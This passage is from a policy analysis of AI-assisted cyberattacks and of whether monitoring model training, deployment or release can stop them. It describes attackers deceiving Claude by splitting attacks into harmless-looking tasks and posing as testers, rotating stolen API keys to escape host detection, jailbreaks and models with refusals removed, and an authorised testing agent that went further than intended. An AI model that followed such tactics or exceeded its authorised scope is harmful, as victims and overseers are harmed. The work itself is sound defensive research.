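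The group's operators chose the targets. Their software then divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the victim's systems, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

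The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At the peak of this activity, the group made several requests a second, far faster than a person could. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities.

Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group went unnoticed. By the time Anthropic stopped the group, it had stolen data and had apparently given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Banning the group's Claude accounts could not remove those teams from the networks. The small number of successful intrusions also does not show that monitoring saved the other targets, because Claude had made mistakes too, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery.

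### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table covers four of them. ShinyHunters is a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. An API key is a code that lets a program use a hosted model on the key owner's account.

| Attacker | Use of Claude | Known period of activity | Damage |
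|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Phishing, breaking into accounts, rewriting malware that security software had recognised | Not given | Emails from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 national identity records from another |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Finding exposed passwords and keys, copying databases | About three weeks on one stolen API key | Over a terabyte from one technology company; data on about 200 customers of another |
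| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Searching for unknown flaws in security products, spying on foreign governments | At least a month of research on flaws | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen records stolen |
| French-speaking political activist | Breaking into parties, media and think tanks; building a search engine for stolen personal data | A month, entirely on stolen API keys | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

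All four attackers had done serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. The company describes the attacks in detail but does not say how it first detected any of them, so it is hard to judge which of its monitoring methods worked. It also chose the most notable cases, and could only choose from attackers it had caught.

Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. These figures show that a host can find many abusive accounts, but not how many Anthropic missed or how many innocent customers it banned.

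The 2026 cases also support CSET's point about harm. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step of the campaign. The damage therefore depended heavily on the attackers' persistence and choice of targets, which no official could have predicted from the amount of computation used to train Claude.

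### Attacks that came to light by other means

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November. The report describes a system called exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that when a software maker publishes a fix, exploit_agent compares the old and new code, infers the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. Google believes an attack by exploit_agent was the first that AI carried out from start to finish without human involvement.

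Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google's evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed to the internet. The server held their tools, Russian-language comments and data stolen from victims. The attackers mainly targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. It is unclear how long they had been operating, but the stolen data shows that some of their attacks had succeeded.

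The server was connected to several leading models and to others that ran locally. The companies hosting the leading models may have received some of the requests, but each would have seen only its own share, and none could have seen the requests to the local models.

Carelessness also exposed a China-based attacker who used a DeepSeek model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the case in July 2026. According to breached.company (2026), the attacker's AI agent accidentally published its working files on the internet, including API keys, target lists and attack logs. Unit 42 discovered the operation by finding these files.

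On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on their defences, warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model plan and carry out a break-in with ordinary hacking tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and partly attributed it to attackers combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

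Artex is the framework receiving the most attention. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines has no host to catch them. If an attacker buys access from an illicit reseller, the host can still check the requests but may attribute them to the wrong person. The French-speaking activist's software rotated stolen API keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic. In May 2026 Google also described attackers who opened accounts automatically, exploited free trials and switched between accounts, all of which make it harder for a host to track one user's behaviour.

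The trade in stolen accounts appears to be growing. SecurityBrief reports that Google found average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. In one case, an intruder broke into a victim's cloud account and switched on AI services there.

Martin gives no figures for how many attackers use open models and how many use resellers, so it is unclear what share of these attackers hosts could still detect. But the NCSC's finding weakens the case for relying on hosts, because attackers are obtaining models in ways that avoid or mislead the hosts.

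### Whether detection comes in time

Even when an attacker uses a closely monitored model, the host may notice too late. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a developer's stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case from Google in which attackers broke into a cloud system, then used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours. A host that reviewed its alerts the next morning could not have prevented either attack.

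Late detection can still limit the damage from a long campaign. The activist had 42 targets and the Chinese state group about 30, so a ban partway through could have protected the targets not yet reached. Victims who learn of a break-in can also change their passwords and remove the intruder's programs.

A host may also see the attacker preparing. Anthropic often sees influence operations, in which people secretly try to manipulate public opinion, while the organisers are still using Claude to plan them and write the material. It stopped several before they had built an audience. These cases are relevant because Commerce's list of worrying capabilities included spreading disinformation.

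Preparation for hacking is harder to judge. The group in Changsha looked for flaws by examining security products and testing exploits on its own copies of them, as a legitimate researcher might. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in one month. Stopping the research early might have prevented later attacks, but Anthropic would have needed a way to distinguish the group from researchers who meant to report what they found.

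The host can respond most quickly by blocking suspicious requests automatically. It then has no time to ask the customer for an explanation, so the value of automatic blocking depends on how often the system is wrong.

### Testers and intruders

An authorised tester and an intruder both scan networks, try passwords and write exploits. Artex and several other frameworks that attackers now use began as tools for authorised testing. The Chinese state group relied mainly on standard, freely available testing programs, so its operators could pass themselves off as testers.

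Many companies offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed that two companies it had broken into and extorted had also paid it legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000.

A host that refused all such requests would deprive defenders of the same help. Anthropic argues that the abilities attackers exploit are also crucial for defence, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but offensive and defensive work do overlap.

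Verifying identity is a partial solution. If a host checks the organisations that register for its strongest hacking models, a false story alone is no longer enough for an intruder. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which is encouraging but only weak evidence for identity checks. The models were new and had other safeguards, and the company could not count attackers it had missed.

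Criminals also have ways to defeat identity checks. A Russian-speaking group described in Anthropic's 2026 report automated sign-up, including identity verification, on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. It also built fake verification websites that relayed a company's real identity check. When a victim completed the check, the group captured the documents and the verified session. These attacks were not aimed at AI hosts, but similar methods might work against them.

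Proof of identity does not show that the target has agreed to a test. An employee of a real security firm could attack a company that is not a client, and a thief could use the firm's API key. The host could ask for the client's written permission and a list of the network addresses it covers, then compare the list with the addresses in the model's commands. This would test for consent more directly, but clients might not want an AI company to know which of their systems were being tested.

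### Rare attackers and false alarms

Attackers make up a small share of a large host's customers, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones by even more than in the search for training runs. Suppose a host has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier detects 99 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

correct flags = 100 × 0.99 = 99

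false flags = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are correct ≈ 99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9 per cent

The classifier finds nearly every attacker, but only about 99 of its 1,100 flags are right. If the host suspended every flagged account automatically, it would cut off about ten innocent customers for each attacker.

If employees first spent an hour checking each flag, the work would take seven people about a month. A large company could afford that. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against automatic suspension than against monitoring, but human review brings back the problem of delay.

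A second automated check could shorten the list. If it kept 90 per cent of the attackers and only 5 per cent of the innocent customers, about 89 attackers and 50 innocent customers would remain, and 64 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. These figures hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Many of the innocent customers are likely to be security testers, and a second classifier that read the same requests would probably also mistake them for attackers. The host would do better to use different evidence, such as the customer's identity or whether the target gave permission.

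The error rate also depends on what the classifier examines. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each harmless request, and its errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 such requests would face this chance of at least one false flag:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

A host that reacted to single requests would therefore suspect most of its busy customers. It can reduce this problem by looking for patterns across many requests, such as the sustained activity that exposed the Chinese state group. But a pattern takes time to emerge, and the attacker can do damage in the meantime.

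### Detection at the victim's network

The owner of the target can recognise an unauthorised attack more easily than the host can, because the owner knows whether it ordered a test. The owner can also look for signs of a break-in without knowing which model the attacker used or where the model ran. Defending the victim's network therefore helps against attackers who use open-weight models or stolen accounts.

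These attacks are currently fairly easy to notice. Martin reports the NCSC's view that the new frameworks are noisy, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. Google also found that the frameworks trade stealth for speed and leave traces in network traffic and code.

The NCSC warned that this advantage may not last. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report already had AI agents that tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. Some of the group's programs also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates. Good practice protects only the organisations that follow it.

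Defenders may also struggle to respond as quickly as attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up.

Stopping intruders at the victim's network would support CSET's claim that use is what matters, but it would not show that the government should identify deployments of AI models on cloud platforms. The victim's security team can stop an intruder without learning whether a model was involved.

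### Which goals the argument supports

CSET's argument is strongest for detection, if the attacker uses a hosted model and the host examines patterns of requests. Published cases show that hosts can detect attacks this way, though often only after some victims have lost data.

Monitoring deployment also supports attribution. Anthropic learned from the Changsha group's use of Claude that two of the group's members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan and that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. No training report would have contained these details. If an attacker used a stolen API key, however, the account details would first lead investigators to the key's owner.

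The support for denial is weaker, because an attacker whose account is banned can carry on with other stolen keys or a downloaded model. For warning, the cases give defenders technical signs to look for, such as addresses and malware names, but only after someone has used them in an attack. Monitoring use cannot reveal a new model's capabilities before it is deployed.

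## The argument from open-weight models

Feldgoise and Dohmen also argued that a foreign attacker can download a model, as the criminals who used Llama 2 did, leaving no training run for a cloud provider to report. But downloading also makes deployment harder to monitor, because the attacker can avoid hosts like the one that caught the groups using Claude.

### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Llama 2 example showed that criminals were willing to use an open-weight model, but not that the model made them much more dangerous, and in 2024 there was reason to doubt that it did. GPT-4o, one of the leading hosted models of that year, completed an average of only 1.7 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated corporate network. An attacker could not have downloaded a model able to carry out a whole break-in, and probably could not have found a hosted one either.

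By the summer of 2026 such a model was available to download. Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, although with ten times GPT-4o's token limit. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a harder test of K3's successor, on three new ranges with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026), but Moonshot cannot restrict how people use a model they have downloaded.

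Open-weight models still fail at many attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

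CSET's premise therefore holds well for the criminal group, which looks for badly protected companies and can abandon difficult targets. It is weaker for the state laboratory, which may want to break into particular networks that it cannot penetrate with any downloadable model.

### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI combines models' scores on different tests into a single index, and keeps a separate version for cyber-security. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the cyber-security version to find when the best hosted models had been about as good as GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Anthropic's Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leading hosted models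 in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

AISI compared pairs of models. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically minded beginner to problems that usually require a decade's experience, and looked for an earlier hosted model with a similar success rate. It then made the same comparison on its cyber ranges. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American institute CAISI, also found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

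| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable hosted model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, corporate range | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI's cyber index | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 6 to 7 months, counted from October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | AISI, three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

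The figures are closer than they look, because Epoch AI and AISI count differently. AISI measures from the release of one model to the release of the other. Epoch AI counted back from October, by which time GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month. Counting back from the weights' release in late August would give a lag of four or five months. Epoch AI's method better describes what an attacker can obtain on a given day, while AISI's estimates how long defenders have after a new hosted model appears.

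The lag also depends on the skill being tested. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's published description of its model of the same name, reports a score of 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That is slightly ahead of two leading hosted models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, while the hosted models scored 78.0 and 76.5. These are Z.ai's own results, but the company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is.

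Some open-weight models are much further behind. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall in a British and American study, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general test scores to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best hosted models on 3 December. Applying that figure to hacking would probably underestimate how much time defenders have.

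In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December it concluded that the gap had broadly held. However, CSET's premise depends less on the size of this gap than on how capable open-weight models are. A criminal needs only a model good enough for the target, and open-weight models improve even when they get no closer to the leaders.

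### Models that no longer refuse

Undoing an open-weight model's training to refuse harmful requests once took time and deep expertise, but Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that it is now much easier. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024.

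The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models whose publishers had labelled them as having no safeguards. Together they had 22 million downloads in 30 days. The number of new ones rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026.

These numbers are a poor measure of how many attackers use such models. One person or program can download the same model many times, and people may want such models for fiction, research or private conversation. Many of the 6,000 may also be too weak to help with a break-in, since removing refusals does not improve a model's hacking ability. The figures do show that an attacker who wants a model without safeguards can easily find one that somebody else has already altered.

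An attacker may not need an altered copy. The original Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found a similar result for GLM-5.2.

Anthropic regards GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview in its ability to build exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and was testing its own products, so its comparison deserves some caution. But AISI and SaferAI, which sell no models, also found that open-weight models rarely or never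 refused.

### A test on Firefox

Researchers at Epoch AI tested what an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM-5.3 against Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes security fixes before they reach users, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaws. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user who visited a web page could have had files stolen from their computer without clicking on anything.

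Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker starting from nothing might therefore need much more than $1,000, though still far less than the cost of training a leading model. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts to attack Google's Chrome browser, which failed. They told Mozilla about an unpublished flaw the model had found, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

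### How much harm open-weight models do

Experts disagree about whether models this capable cause serious harm. In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of its Mythos model in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of capability, and more than a month after GLM-5.3's release he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more incidents, but thought the result would look "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

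Lambert then reconsidered, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) lists the warnings he had been answering. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that if such capabilities spread, the consequences "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, because the model could give attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all software.

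Lambert largely stands by his earlier view, but says he is nervous about it and is not a cyber-security expert. He expects an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works with software, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for it. He still distinguishes this change from a failure of public infrastructure. The Firefox experiment illustrates his reasoning, since an attacker with the exploit would still have to get people to visit the web page and then make use of the stolen files.

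His evidence is weaker for the hypothetical leak in April than for the release of GLM-5.3. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months. According to Fasano and colleagues, it helped them find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If Anthropic had lost control of Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had the model before defenders had done most of that work. The calm after August could mean that the early warnings were exaggerated, or that the preparation helped.

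A month is also a short time to look for harm, because victims may not discover a break-in until much later. Black October does not prove the warnings right either. Software becomes safer when defenders find and repair a flaw, though the published repair may help attackers until users install it. The number of disclosures does not show how many attacks followed or which models the attackers used.

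Evidence from actual attacks is mixed. Adrian Sanabria, who writes a newsletter for security professionals, argued in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that ordinary criminals rarely need a model to find new flaws because years-old ones still work. He had seen no increase in attacks using previously unknown flaws by mid-September, but expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it could do the whole job. The NCSC later reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and attributed it partly to cheap open models, which fits his expectation.

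On this evidence, open-weight models have made attacks cheaper and more frequent but have not yet caused the disaster that the strongest warnings described. Cheaper and more frequent attacks are enough to support CSET's argument, because the Commerce Department's proposal concerned models that could "assist or automate" attacks, and a downloaded model can do both.

### Defenders who need a model of their own

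In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face through the system that processes datasets, collected login credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to investigate more than 17,000 recorded events. The company first sent the attacker's commands and files to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

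Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped the company reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, in hours rather than the usual days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials left the company's systems. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders have a capable model ready to run before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

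Hugging Face has an interest in open-weight models, since it distributes them, but the episode is still a good example of the harm false alarms can do. The security firm in the test cases could face the same problem during a job. The intruder was probably not using an open-weight model. ThreatDown describes the agent as part of an authorised security test that went further than intended, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says the breach involved OpenAI's models.

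Defenders also use open-weight models to find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that it rates as critical or high-severity, some of them in the widely used Linux operating system. It has offered to scan the code of open-source projects, whose volunteer maintainers may have no access to the restricted programmes that American companies run for selected defenders.

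Lambert thinks open models help keep attackers and defenders in balance, but it is too early to know. The defender of a large network has to install each patch on every machine, while an attacker may need only one that was missed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side open-weight models help more, and recommend that software makers deliver patches faster. But any policy that treated everyone running a capable open-weight model as a suspect would also make suspects of defenders like Hugging Face.

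### What the premise does to deployment monitoring

CSET's objection to training reports succeeds because a criminal group that downloads an open-weight model has no training run for a cloud provider to report. Open-weight models give much weaker support to CSET's further suggestion that Commerce might target attackers more precisely by identifying deployments on cloud platforms. A group that can download a model can also run it outside a cloud platform. If the group does rent cloud servers, the provider sees an account and a bill but not the requests sent to the model, and an attack takes millions of times less computing than a reportable training run.

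Memory requirements still push some attackers towards rented machines. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each, so a user would need at least ten H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. But Hugging Face already lists 37 compressed versions of the model, which generally need less memory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the general performance of the leading models within a year. If the same held for hacking, a criminal in 2027 could run a model about as good at hacking as the best of early 2026 at home, where no cloud provider would see it.

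Attackers who pay a company to run an open-weight model for them again have a host that could stop them, but the Firefox experiment suggests that such hosts may not intervene. Ament and colleagues report that no provider they used, including Z.ai itself, refused or blocked anything. They had truthfully described the work as a security exercise, so the providers were right not to stop them. But their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's, and a criminal could have given the same description.

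Monitoring by hosts therefore works best against attackers who want the latest capabilities, which only hosted models offer. As open-weight models improve, fewer attackers need to risk detection by a host. If the intruder in the test cases switches to a downloaded model after a ban, monitoring will have delayed the intruder somewhat and perhaps set their capabilities back by a few months.

### Whether a report on the original training would have helped

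Someone had to train each open-weight model, though, and a government that stopped GLM-5.3's training run would have kept the model from every later user. This is the best reply to CSET's premise, because it gives governments a reason to monitor training even if attackers never train models themselves.

One difficulty with the reply is that four Chinese companies, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, developed many of the leading open-weight models. They would have appeared in an American provider's reports only if they had rented its machines, and the United States restricts the computing they can obtain. The rule also would not have covered Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which Raschka placed 177 days behind the leading hosted models.

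Suppose Z.ai had nevertheless trained its models on American machines. *GLM-5.3* explains that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. The two models therefore shared the large training run that a compute threshold is most likely to catch. Z.ai's tests show how much they differed afterwards:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding known flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
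| ExploitBench, developing exploits | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |

An official who knew only the size of the original run could not have predicted the difference. The bureau's definition of training included post-training, so Z.ai's provider might have had to file a second report, but only if the further training exceeded whatever threshold Commerce chose.

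Z.ai did not fully foresee the result either, writing that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it expanded post-training. Yet according to Axios, the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. That would have been a valuable warning sign, and the proposed reports did call for information on training practices. But a cloud provider cannot normally see what a customer's model is practising, so Z.ai would have had to supply the information.

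Even from a full and honest report, officials would have learned little that they could not soon find in public sources. Anthropic had announced in April that a model could build sophisticated exploits, and warned that others would follow. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, described its hacking ability, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it worked on safeguards. By then, defenders knew more about the coming threat than they could have learned from a count of operations.

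To keep the model from attackers, officials would have needed a reason to stop a company that was training an ordinary commercial product and had not attacked anyone. They would also have needed to stop its competitors, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three months after Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3. Preventing one release might have given defenders a few more months, which could have been useful while they were still repairing thousands of flaws, but it would not have kept the capability from attackers for long.

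Open-weight models also weaken the strongest argument for training reports, which concerned the state laboratory. The laboratory could now download a capable model and improve it with further training, as Z.ai improved its own. Z.ai's description does not give the amount of computing this took, so it is unclear whether a laboratory copying the method would stay below a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. But it would need far less computing than if it also had to train the base model, and might be able to use chips it already owned.

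## Release as a third point of control

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights. During that time, testers could examine the finished model, but attackers could not download it. Every developer has some time, however short, between finishing a model and releasing it (letting other people use it or download its weights). In that period, testers can measure how well the model hacks, whereas a training report gives little more than the size of the run. The developer can also still limit access, which it cannot do once the weights are public.

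Release often happens in steps. A developer may give a model to a few partners, then sell access to the public through its own servers, and later publish the weights or keep them private for good.

### Testing a finished model

Testers can give a finished model the tasks an attacker would give it. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*, AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos did so in three of ten. An official could use that result to warn companies with similar networks.

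Developers can test the safeguards too. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one of Nvidia's older A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many requests. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also describes tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome. Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

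Testing on this scale takes little computing compared with training. An A100 is rated at about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 700,000 GPU-hours come to roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, less than 1 per cent of the American threshold for a training run.

A test shows only the minimum a model can do. AISI's results showed that a higher token limit or a newer version of the same model can raise the score. OpenAI concedes that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used". An official who relied on such tests would need to know how much computing power the testers allowed, and would need a new test whenever the developer improved the model.

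### Who gets which version

A developer that knows what its model can do may give different users different versions. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cyber-security and biology, and is generally available. Organisations working in cyber-security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026).

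OpenAI verifies people who do security work through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Claw Times describes its three levels as they stood for GPT-5.5:

| Version | Who could use it | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General users | Whatever the standard safeguards allow |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, sorting reports of flaws, analysing malware, designing ways to detect attacks, checking patches |
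| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders responsible for critical infrastructure | Simulated attacks, authorised break-ins, controlled tests of exploits |

OpenAI said it was extending the programme to thousands of verified individuals, according to The AI Track.

At both companies, access depends largely on who the applicants are and what work they do. A firm hired to test clients' security by breaking into their networks needs the most permissive version, but OpenAI first offered that version to people defending critical infrastructure. So a testing firm whose clients are shops and law offices might have passed verification and still not had access to the model it needed.

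### The June 2026 order

Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the federal government a part in decisions about release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the NSA use classified tests of cyber capability to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Order 14110 had based its threshold on the number of operations used to train a model.

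The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer works with officials to choose these partners, who get access before the public.

The administration finished the framework around the end of July but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the review, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment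 and keeps detailed logs of who uses it.

Officials asked for models as close to release as possible. They would then test nearly the same product the public would get, but the developer would have little time to fix any problems they found.

In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know who in government would review the models. One source described the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had also told the industry they might add open-weight models.

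### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used compulsion, imposing export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Three days earlier, Anthropic had launched Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the controls required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

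Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and says other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem, and its account is hard to check because officials, it says, gave their evidence only verbally.

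Testing before the launch did not prevent this dispute. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. The government therefore knew a good deal about the model before its release, but objected only afterwards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because no formal testing process or agreed threshold lay behind it. This criticism is fair, because testing how capable a model is does not settle whether it should be released unless someone has decided how much capability is too much.

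Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

The episode also showed how much control a developer keeps over a hosted model. Anthropic could withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people within hours. If it had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working despite the letter.

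### The control on model weights

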